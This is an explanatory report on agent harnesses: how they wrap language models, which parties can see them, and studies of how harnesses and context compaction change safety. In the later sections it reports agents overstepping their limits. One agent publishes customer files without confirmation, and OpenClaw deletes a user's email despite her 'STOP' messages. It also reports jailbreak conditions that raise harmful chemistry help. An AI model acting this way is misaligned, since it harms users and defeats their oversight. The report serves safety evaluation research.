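# How AI developers learn about the harnesses their models run in

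## What a harness does and who runs it

A large language model takes in text and returns text. To open a file, look up an order or send an email, it needs a surrounding program to write its instructions, offer it tools, carry out the actions it requests and feed back the results. Engineers call this program a harness, or sometimes a scaffold, and they call a model together with its harness an agent. The developer of a model is the organisation that trains it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The deployer is whoever puts the model into a product or workflow and runs the harness. One company can be both, as when Anthropic runs its Claude models inside its own coding product. Very often they are different, and the model's behaviour in use then depends partly on software that its developer did not write and cannot fully inspect.

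*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding harnesses, traces the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026, and usage still varies. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the environment as separate parts of the agent. *Harness Engineering* uses the word for everything except the model. This wider sense suits questions about visibility better, because the code behind the tools is one of the things a developer usually does not receive. An "evaluation harness" is a different kind of program, which runs a finished agent through a set of test tasks.

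### One pass through the loop

In an invented example, an online shop builds a refund agent on a developer's API, the interface through which the shop's software sends text to the model and gets text back. The shop writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that come before the conversation. It tells the model to be courteous, to check the order before promising anything, and never to refund goods bought more than thirty days ago without asking a member of staff. The shop also provides three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and email the customer. A rule in the shop's own code approves refunds of up to $50 automatically and holds larger ones for an employee. The harness shortens the history when a conversation grows long, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window).

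A customer writes that a $35 kettle arrived broken. The harness first assembles the context: the system prompt, a definition of each tool (its name, a short description and the arguments it accepts), the conversation so far and the new message. It sends all this to the model, which outputs either a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to perform an action. Here the model calls the look-up tool, with the order number as the argument.

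The harness reads the call and checks whether its rules permit it. Looking up an order is harmless, so the harness runs the query, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The second output is a request to refund $35. The shop's code compares the amount with the $50 limit, approves the request and instructs the payment service. The third output is a request to email the customer. The fourth is a closing message with no tool call, so the loop ends. The harness calls the model four times, and the shop's software performs all three actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

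If the kettle had cost $80, an employee would have had to approve the refund, and might have refused. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* is the manual for a toolkit that lets other companies build on the loop inside Claude Code. With this toolkit, a model whose tool call is refused receives a rejection message in place of a tool result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The toolkit also lets a deployer approve certain tools in advance, block others, or install "hooks", small programs that can change or stop a tool call before it runs. Deployers can cap the number of round trips and the money spent, but there is no cap on either by default.

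The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, has to supply the history each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how each request repeats the whole conversation so far, which makes the total data sent grow with the square of the conversation's length. Codex also inserts text before the user's first message that gives the folders it may write to, when to ask for permission, any instructions in the user's settings file, and the current working directory. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction.

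Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and a code sandbox, on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the deployer's software gets any response. But Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that deployers write and run themselves, like the shop's three.

### The parts of a harness

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components. They intend these as headings for a standard record of what surrounded a model. They kept a component only if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or its own way of failing, and could plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the refund agent, with a few details filled in.

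| Component | What it controls | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent breaks up a task, orders the steps and stops | Look up the order, refund, email; stop when an output contains no tool call |
| Context and memory | What the model receives and what persists between calls | The customer's messages, the order record, the shortened history |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how output becomes action | The three tools and the code that connects them to the shop's systems |
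| Operational knowledge | Lasting instructions and procedures | The system prompt, including the thirty-day rule |
| Sandboxing | Technical limits on files, networks and processes | The agent can reach the order database, the payment service and the mail server, and nothing else |
| Permission model | Which actions run automatically, need approval or are off limits | Refunds up to $50 go through; larger ones wait for an employee |
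| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on outputs, and records for diagnosis | A check that the refund does not exceed the price paid; a log of tool calls |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries, timeouts | If the payment service times out, try again without paying twice |

Some of these seem to do the same job but fail in different ways. Sandboxing and permissions both restrict what an agent can do, but a refund agent that can reach only the payment service may still refund the wrong customer, which is a permissions failure inside an intact sandbox. Likewise, a strict approval rule does not help against a process that has already escaped its technical boundary. Gertler and colleagues argue from this that a company that reports a single "security layer" has not told anyone which of the two failures its product is exposed to. Instructions and context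 can also fail separately. The shop's refund policy can be correct while the order record given to the model is a week out of date.

The shop's two refund limits also work differently. The thirty-day rule is a sentence in the system prompt and works only as long as the model follows it, while the $50 rule is code and holds whatever the model outputs. Gertler and colleagues make the general point that written guidance is context visible to the model rather than an enforced permission, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

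The evidence for the eight headings comes from coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues call their application elsewhere a hypothesis. A shop assistant may need different headings, or fewer. Barbaste and colleagues, who divide the same material into seven subsystems, found enormous variation even among coding harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness, consists of about 100 lines of code, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a second language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. Someone who knows only which model an agent runs on therefore knows rather little about the controls that could stop it.

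### Who runs harnesses, and how they reach a model

AI developers run some of the best-known harnesses themselves, including Claude Code and Codex, but even these can be set up in different ways. The command-line version of Codex is open source and runs on the user's machine, where a settings file can replace the standard instructions and connect the program to any server that uses the same protocol, including one OpenAI doesn't run. Anthropic's toolkit lets other companies build Claude Code's loop into their own products and choose its tools and permissions.

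Other harnesses come from software vendors. Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in agent and sends prompts to several model providers. It was the standard example of an independent vendor until SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). A company that runs a harness may therefore compete with the developer whose model runs in it, which gives the company a reason to keep the harness's details private.

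Other companies, like the shop, build directly on an API. They can write the loop themselves or rent much of it. InfoQ's *The Agent Harness* compares two versions of the same finance assistant. One runs on a harness that Amazon's cloud business manages, and the other runs on a harness that a company assembles from open components and operates itself. In the rented version, Amazon is an additional party that operates part of the system between the model and the task.

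Finally, individuals and firms install open-source harnesses. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) covers one of these, a personal agent whose second major version changed its memory, plugins, automations and security. A person who installs OpenClaw at home is a deployer and can rewrite any part of it, but has no compliance department and may not know that the term applies to them.

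Harnesses can also run other harnesses. OpenHands, an open-source system in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI as interchangeable engines, and a program from the data company Databricks coordinates eleven vendors' harnesses. In these setups, several organisations may each have written some of the instructions and permission rules.

All these deployers reach a model by one of four routes, and what the developer learns depends heavily on which.

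- **The developer's own API.** The deployer's requests go to servers that the developer operates.
- **A cloud reseller.** The deployer buys access through a large cloud platform. For Claude, Anthropic lists Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI.
- **A third-party host.** A separate company runs the model on its own hardware and sells access to it. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* names Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks among its providers of this kind.
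- **Self-hosted open weights.** The deployer downloads the parameters of an open-weight model and runs it on machines under its own control, so that no request need ever reach the developer.

Users cannot always tell from a product what route their prompts take to the model's developer. Even when a programmer enters a personal API key in Cursor, prompts go through Cursor's servers first, because Cursor does its "final prompt building" there. In Zed, a rival editor, data sent with the customer's own key goes directly to the model provider, and Zed neither processes nor stores it, according to Zed's *Subprocessor List*.

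### What each party can see

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem more exactly by modelling the supply chain as a directed graph. Each node is a component, such as a model or a dataset, together with the organisation that owns it, and an arrow runs from each component to whatever is built from it. An organisation generally knows the components that feed directly into its own, and perhaps the ones a step further back, but not the whole graph. If it can see back *m* steps, it cannot see interactions among components more than *m* steps away, so it will not know to watch for their consequences.

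That model looks upstream, from a product back to its ingredients, and leaves out harnesses. A developer that wants to know about harnesses has to look downstream. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) comes closer to describing that view, using the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a third adds guardrails and company knowledge, and the user's own history personalises the result. Each organisation can generally see and control only the parts it manages. Neumann and Singh argue that publishing the model's weights does not solve this, because the software around an open model can be as opaque as the software around a closed one. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it establishes that blind spots are to be expected, but not how large they are in any particular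 deployment.

Neither the developer nor the deployer can see everything that shapes an agent. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the developer sets rules that nobody downstream can override, the deployer adds instructions for its own purpose, and the user writes on top of both. None of the three has a full view of the others' constraints. Bolin explains that in OpenAI's API, the harness supplies the tool definitions and the deployer's instructions, while OpenAI's server controls the content of a separate system message that takes priority over them.

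When a customer calls the API directly, the developer receives the system prompt the customer wrote, because the model runs on the developer's servers and can only respond to text that reaches it. Each request from Codex carries the instructions, the tool definitions and the accumulated conversation, and OpenAI's server assembles the prompt from them. The refund agent's requests contain the thirty-day rule, the three tool definitions, the complaint about the kettle and the order record. Whether the developer stores any of this text and whether its staff may read it are separate questions.

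The request doesn't include the shop's code. According to Anthropic, Claude receives a tool's definition and its result, but never its implementation. After the kettle refund, the developer's servers get a line of text reporting that $35 went to the customer. They could get the same line if the payment had failed and the shop's software did not detect the failure, or if someone at the shop had deleted the $50 rule.

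## How much the harness changes a model's safety

The more a harness changes a model's behaviour, the more a developer loses by not seeing it, because a single test before release is less likely to show how the model will behave in the refund agent or anywhere else. Researchers measure this effect by keeping the model fixed, changing the software around it, and counting how often each combination does something unsafe. Their results range from almost no difference to a rise of 70 percentage points, partly because the studies count very different things.

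### Three simple harnesses and a bare model

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on the same questions from four safety benchmarks, both in a single direct call to the model and through each of three simple harnesses.

- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. Each question follows a short passage, and where the passage doesn't contain the answer, the unbiased choice is "unknown".
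- TruthfulQA (817) offers one true answer among popular misconceptions.
- A sycophancy set (500) asks for an opinion after the user has described their own views, and checks whether the model simply agrees.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) check that a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound alarming.

The first harness, ReAct, lets the model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. In the critic harness, the model drafts an answer, and a second copy with different instructions reviews it for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy may then revise the draft once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one without seeing the original question. A final call uses the original question and the workers' answers to choose a final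 answer.

Gringras analysed 60,112 of the study's 62,808 responses. Most of the excluded responses came from the wrong version of Gemini. Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting any data, Gringras had decided to count differences within two percentage points as negligible. ReAct and the critic stayed within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

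The models fail on about 24 of every 100 questions when asked directly and about 31 when asked through map-reduce. At this 7.3-point difference, a deployer who switched to map-reduce would get roughly one extra failure in every 14 queries. That rate holds only for this mix of questions. On TruthfulQA alone, it is one extra failure in every 5 queries, while on the refusal benchmark map-reduce improved the score by 8.4 points.

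The reassuring result for ReAct deserves less weight than its narrow margin suggests. Its only tools were a calculator, a search over the question's own text and a scratchpad, and the models called one in only about a quarter of runs. This makes the result weak evidence about agents that can take actions such as paying refunds. The critic's average also combines two opposite effects that nearly cancel. The critic raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer.

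### The missing answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce was dropping the answer options. Gringras recorded the calls inside 150 map-reduce runs. The options were present in 75 of the 150 original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options they had never seen.

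In a separate run on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras added the options back to every worker's prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 189 safely when asked directly and 157 through map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, recovering 29 of the 32 lost answers (91%). DeepSeek V3.2 recovered 66% of its loss, Mistral Large 2 recovered 63%, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 Maverick recovered none.

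Much of the 7.3 points was therefore an artefact of testing a harness with questions it was bound to mangle, though how much is less clear. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the first version of the study, Gringras reported a recovery of 40–89% and concluded, "The scaffold finding was actually a format finding." The revised paper of October 2026 is more cautious, because adding the options also changes the workers' instructions, so the experiment cannot divide the loss between format and reasoning. This reading fits the data better, since recovery ranged from nothing to 91%. The revision also shrank one of the supporting results. The rise in BBQ scores when models answered in their own words instead of picking an option was 16.2 points in the first version and 4.8 in the revised one.

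Customers rarely send a shop multiple-choice questions, so this loss would seldom occur in deployment. But a harness that gives each worker only part of a task can also leave out other details, such as a condition buried in a customer's complaint, and compaction can similarly remove instructions.

In a further experiment, Gringras built a harness that chained four calls and changed only the wording of its instructions, varying how insistently they told the model to review its answers. Neutral wording moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Insistent instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, and models more often answered "unknown" when the passage plainly gave the answer. Equally insistent instructions about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. Every version used four calls, so the wording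 made the difference. On a direct API call, the developer receives the instructions, but nothing marks them as the cause of worse answers.

### Effects that differ by model

The pooled figures also don't show how much the effect varied between models. The three right-hand columns below give the change in each model's share of safe answers, in percentage points, compared with asking the model directly.

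| Model | Safe when asked directly | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (without the sycophancy set) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

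The harness's effect differs most between models on sycophancy. Under map-reduce, the share of questions on which Opus resisted the user's view fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same questions. The average change across the five models with usable data was 0.4 points, which hides these large shifts in opposite directions.

Gringras's tentative explanation is that a model, while splitting up a question, sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did so on half the questions and Llama on about a quarter. Opus resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time when it had copied such details and 46.0% when it had not. The two rates come from different sets of questions, though, so the copying may not be the cause of the difference.

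These findings all concern fairly mild properties (bias, flattery, truthfulness and refusals) and come from harnesses built for an experiment. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and found that the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points when Opus is excluded.

### Scientific agents and harmful chemistry

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both without a harness and inside each of five published harnesses for scientific work. They sent each request three times and counted it as harmful compliance if automated judges built on GPT-5.5 found harmful help in at least one of the three responses. They sent the requests as written and also under three adversarial conditions intended to get past refusals, one of which was adaptive.

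The table gives the percentage of requests that produced harmful help, for the bare model and for two of the harnesses, DrugAgent and STELLA.

| Model | Direct: bare | Direct: DrugAgent | Direct: STELLA | Adaptive: bare | Adaptive: DrugAgent | Adaptive: STELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 72 | 2 | 56 | 58 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 50 | 4 | 2 | 38 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10 | 28 | 8 | 10 | 28 | 50 |
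| GPT-6-Luna | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 30 |

The DrugAgent harness raised GPT-5.2's harmful compliance by 70 points, even without adversarial wording, but had no such effect on GPT-6-Luna. Under the adaptive condition, STELLA's harmful compliance rate rose by 6 to 52 points, and it did worse than DrugAgent with every model. Testing only direct requests would have missed this, because STELLA caused no rise on them with any of the four models.

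Under the adaptive condition, three models' rates rose in all five harnesses. GPT-5.5 went from 2% without a harness to between 38% and 60% with one, GPT-5.6-Luna from 10% to between 28% and 66%, and GPT-6-Luna from 2% to between 8% and 30%. GPT-5.2 was already at 56% without a harness, and one harness, CACTUS, lowered it to 36%. In the other two adversarial conditions, the changes ranged from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 52.

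These effects are large, but the test used only 50 requests, so each request shifts a rate by two percentage points. The rates are also higher because they count the worst of three responses to each request. Averaged over the three attempts, GPT-5.2's rate still rose from 1.3% to 50.0% with DrugAgent. No chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Some may well have been wrong, because GPT-5.2 answered only 28% of a set of hard science questions correctly inside DrugAgent, compared with 62% on its own.

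The zero for GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent also needs careful interpretation, because the model explicitly refused 46.0% of direct requests without the harness but only 8.7% inside it. Harmful compliance didn't rise, but a later model that makes fewer technical mistakes might complete more of the requests that GPT-6-Luna stopped refusing.

Lee and colleagues could not establish which part of a harness makes a model less safe. With GPT-5.5, switching off STELLA's external tools moved the adaptive rate from 54% to 52%, while switching off its memory instead moved it to 56%. The rate for Biomni, another of the five, went from 56% to 60% without its tools. Tools alone evidently don't explain the rise. That leaves the instructions, the repeated calls and the way the harness routes work, but these parts depend on one another too closely to be separated by simply removing one.

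A harness can also make a model safer. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark when they ran as plain tool-calling agents. They refused more than 90% of these tasks, without retraining, when they were given a safety-reasoning step and a tool for refusing. They carried out the remaining tasks more harmfully than before, probably because they had not recognised those tasks as harmful.

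### One fact in the system prompt

A harness can change a model's behavior without adding tools or extra calls. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respond differently when the system prompt identifies the user's demographic group than when the user's own message does. The study used six models from 2024 and 50 groups, such as Christians and socialists. Each model described every group in about 200 words, and a separate program scored how negative each description was.

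Neumann and colleagues measured bias by subtracting the lowest negativity score across the 50 audiences from the highest for each described group, then averaging these ranges. A model that described each group the same way to every audience would score zero. Five of the six models scored higher when the information about the audience was in the system prompt than when the user provided it. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. The exception was GPT-4o mini, with a difference of approximately zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but gave a neutral description when the user provided the same information.

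However, the two versions differ in wording as well as position. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. Some of the measured bias may come from the model following that instruction. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about position than the paper's title suggests, but it still shows that a line or two of a deployer's text can change what a model says about other people.

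Neumann and colleagues also had the models rank people for scarce resources such as organ transplants. For five of the six models, the system-prompt version moved the rankings further from those the model gave with no demographic information. A developer that received all of these requests could find the bias only by comparing many replies to different audiences, because no single reply would look wrong.

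### Evidence that the harness matters little

By contrast, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the choice of harness changed a model's pass rate on coding tasks by at most 8 percentage points. The study ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of them in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands, while MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The harness had a much larger effect on the number of tokens used (the units of text that providers bill for). For each task solved, Qwen used about 28,000 tokens in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many, and the ratio for MiniMax was almost the same. The agents took similar numbers of turns, so most of the difference probably came from the amount of text in each turn.

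Fifty tasks are too few to show that harnesses perform equally. The 95% interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points, and most of the other differences are too small to tell from chance. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses largely the same system prompt, which made the comparison cleaner but removed one of the main ways real harnesses differ.

*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026), a blog post, draws a similar conclusion about the strongest models from data that the software company Ramp published. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.4% of coding tasks in its own harness and 73.0% in a generic one. Claude Opus 5.5 did 3.4 points better in the generic harness, while GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each did 9.8 points worse. Across 13 models, the more capable ones tended to lose less in the generic harness, but the evidence for this trend is only suggestive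 (p = 0.051). The trend is plausible because a more capable model is better able to work around a clumsy tool and depends less on the harness to keep it on task.

### Equal capability and unequal harm

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether a strong model's safety depends on its harness. It measured capability and harm separately in the same coding agents. Feng and colleagues ran 11 models in up to five harnesses on 212 tasks, each containing a trap, such as a software package that secretly sends out passwords. Every task had a harmless twin with the trap removed. They scored an agent's safety only on tasks whose twin it had completed in all four attempts, so that an agent would not be rated safe just because it couldn't do the task. They counted a task as harmful if any of four runs caused damage, and checked for damage with programs that inspected files,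 logs and servers.

GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both Mini-SWE-Agent and Codex, so the two agents would have scored the same on a benchmark of coding ability. But it caused harm on 28.4% of the eligible tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent and 77.0% in Codex.

GLM-5.3 was an outlier. The other ten models each had a gap of 6 to 15 points between their best and worst harness. Feng and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more for strong models than for weak ones, the reverse of the trend in Ramp's capability data. They base this on individual tasks, where strong models are more likely than weak ones to do harm in one harness but not in another. The pattern is less clear in the overall rates, because the two weakest models had gaps of 8 and 11 points, within the range of the stronger ones.

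One run suggests how a harness can have this effect. A user asked Kimi-K3, working in Codex, to let anyone download a company's internal support files without logging in. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. But Codex's instructions are to keep going until the problem is solved, and its approval setting in this test was "never". Kimi-K3 reasoned that "stopping to ask for confirmation isn't really an option" and published the files. In another run with the same harness, Kimi-K3 decided that the instruction to work autonomously didn't cover safety decisions, and stopped. The harness's wording apparently made the model more likely to publish the files but didn't guarantee that it would.

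Feng and colleagues ran these agents with many of the controls off. Codex ran without approvals or its built-in sandbox, and Claude Code ran without permission checks. The study's figures therefore show how a harness changes what a model tries to do, but not what the harness might have blocked. A deployer that keeps those controls on could see much less damage.

The chemistry study also found that capability and safety can change separately. With GPT-5.2, STELLA raised accuracy on the science questions from 62% to 76% and left direct harmful compliance at 2%. ChemToolAgent, another of the five harnesses, raised accuracy to 68% and harmful compliance to 20%. DrugAgent cut accuracy to 28% and raised harmful compliance to 72%. A pass rate can miss these changes in safety because, as *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) points out, an agent can return a correct and harmless answer after opening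 files it had no permission to use.

Capability studies bear on safety in one way, by showing how agents fail. In Vats and Golev's tests, when the two models got stuck, they tended to stop in Goose but more often submitted plausible, wrong solutions in OpenHands. An agent that submits such solutions leaves its supervisor with more to check. But a small difference in pass rates between two harnesses is not evidence that they differ little in how much harm a model does.

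### What a test of the bare model supports

The dispute over how much harnesses affect safety is largely about averages. The choice of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's data, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. In *ActBench*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on office agents succeeded between 10.1% and 94.4% of the time across models in one harness, but between 73.7% and 94.4% across harnesses with one model. Such figures suggest that the model matters more than the harness, but they don't rule out a 70-point rise for the particular model and harness that a deployer uses.

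A bad result on a bare model is probably more informative to a developer than a good one. The weakest model in the tests by Feng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B, caused harm on 89% to 98% of tasks in all five harnesses. GLM-5.3 looked fairly safe in Mini-SWE-Agent, the closest of the five to a bare model, but was dangerous in Codex. A deployer can still overturn a bad result by adding a step designed for safety, as GPT-4o's new refusals showed.

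Safety comparisons between models also depend on the harness. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark covering 14 pairings of model and harness, found that the models' safety rankings could change substantially from one harness to another. A test showing that a developer's model is safer than a rival's when neither has a harness therefore doesn't establish that it will be safer in a customer's product.

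The bare test is still useful as a control. Lee and colleagues needed it to tell that GPT-5.2 refused nearly every direct request on its own and that the failures arose inside DrugAgent. For the comparison, a developer also has to run the same requests through the harness, or through a simulated deployment that resembles it. The developer could partly simulate the refund agent. If its terms allow staff to read the shop's requests, they can test the model with the system prompt and the three tool definitions, but they would have to guess at the code behind the tools, including the $50 rule.

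## How shortened context removes safety instructions

The refund agent's thirty-day rule is in the system prompt, which a harness normally resends with every call. Other rules appear only in the conversation history. Suppose an employee asks the agent to review 400 complaints about a batch of kettles and adds, "Suggest refunds, but don't issue any until I confirm." When the history outgrows the context window, the harness has to remove something. If it removes the employee's sentence, the model continues reviewing complaints with access to a refund tool but no instruction to wait. The shop's $50 limit wouldn't block the refunds, because each kettle costs $35.

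An agent may break a safety rule for three reasons, and each needs a different fix. Truncation, which often happens without a warning, may have deleted the rule along with other old text. Compaction may have replaced the history with a summary that omits the rule. Or the rule may still be in the input, but the model gives it too little weight among tens of thousands of other words.

### From a full history to a short one

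Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the procedure that Codex, Claude Code and most other popular agents share. With the kettle complaints, it would go like this:

1. Every complaint and order record that the agent looks up lengthens the history, which begins with the employee's message.
2. Before each call, the harness compares the length with a set threshold. Below the threshold, it sends everything.
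3. Above the threshold, it either selects parts of the history to keep or asks a model to summarise the whole of it.
4. The shorter text replaces the history in all later requests, and new messages and results accumulate after it.
5. When the text grows too long again, the harness summarises the old summary together with whatever has followed.

Once the shortened text omits the rule, nothing in this loop restores it. The harness usually stores the full transcript, but the model no longer receives it. Rereading the transcript each time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that using Claude Fable 5 to summarize an 800,000-token history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per user query.

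Products differ in what they cut first. Codex summarizes right away, while Claude Code first tries steps that take less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs, and OpenCode can delete old tool outputs as a separate step. These early steps leave the user's messages intact, so they should remove fewer rules, except for rules that the agent read in a file. OpenAI also offers compaction on its own servers. This returns all the user's messages followed by a single compacted item, so the employee's sentence should remain there too.

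A summariser has to select what to keep before the next request is known. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a problem with two people. Alice sees the whole history and sends Bob one message of limited length, which Bob must use to answer a question Alice didn't know in advance. They prove that the shortest summary able to answer a set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do it, so no summariser, however capable, can meet that error rate with a shorter summary. Compacting the summary again can remove more information but can't restore any.

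This theorem doesn't explain the loss of the employee's rule, which would take up perhaps a dozen tokens and fit easily. More likely, the rule was given low priority because harnesses ask for summaries that let the work continue. "The user wants refunds for faulty kettles; 212 of 400 complaints reviewed" is enough for that. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Boundary* that progress is easy to state in positive terms, whereas a rule often concerns something that must not happen, and a summary can omit it and still read as complete.

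### Truncation defaults

Whether anyone notices a truncation depends on the software and its settings. By default, OpenAI's Responses API rejects a request that exceeds the context window and returns an error. If a deployer changes the truncation setting to "auto", the server instead drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, without returning an error. The employee's rule is in the first message, so it would be among the first items dropped. *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reports that "auto" began cutting at about 75,000 tokens, far below the model's limit, though this is one user's observation.

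OpenAI's Realtime API also drops messages from the beginning of the conversation, according to *Class RealtimeTruncation*, a reference page for a Java library. Deployers can turn this off and receive an error instead. The error interrupts the work, but deployers at least learn from it that the conversation no longer fits.

Programs that run models on a user's own machine can have much smaller limits. Ollama's *Context length* lists a default of 4,000 tokens for graphics cards with less than 24 gigabytes of memory, 32,000 for those with 24 to 48 gigabytes, and 256,000 above that. It recommends at least 64,000 for agents, about sixteen times the default on the smallest cards.

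When a chat exceeded the context limit, an older version of Ollama, 0.5.13, kept the system messages and the latest message, dropped the oldest of the others, and recorded this only in a debugging log, according to its source code. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a chapter of an online course, describes the same behaviour and warns that users see no error. A later version has settings that control whether the program truncates a chat, according to its listing on pkg.go.dev.

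Other local programs make different choices. In an example from Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing*, Docker's model runner returned an error when a request was too long. A copy of LM Studio's documentation lists three options: stop, drop the oldest messages, or cut the middle while keeping the system prompt and the first user message. Cutting the middle would protect the employee's rule, but not a rule added an hour later.

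Cohere's API can shorten documents as well as conversations. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* explains that with the "AUTO" setting, the server ranks the documents by relevance and drops the least relevant until the text fits. For a question about a broken kettle, a refund policy might rank below a product manual, even though the policy determines what the agent may do.

### Summer Yue's inbox

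In the best-known case of an agent apparently losing a rule when its context was shortened, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported on February 23, 2026 that OpenClaw had started deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows the agent running deletion commands while she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

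Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of deleted emails. Yue said that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

That explanation is Yue's, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to her. It fits the sequence of events, but she was not certain it was complete. When another user suggested that instructions telling the agent to be proactive might have contributed, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, then added, "Maybe I missed something." A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages. The harness may have held them until the running task finished, but this is a guess.

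Afterwards, the agent told Yue that it had saved the approval requirement to memory as a hard rule. This can protect her next time only if the harness puts the saved rule back into the model's context after each compaction.

### Reproducing the failure

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, designed an experiment to resemble Yue's case. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 messages, most of them from the public archive of Enron's email. They asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to." Its deletion tool worked immediately, with no separate approval step. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary, and a scripted user sent a message such as "Keep going." None of the scripted messages authorised a deletion.

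The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted email in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the rule was missing from the summary. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

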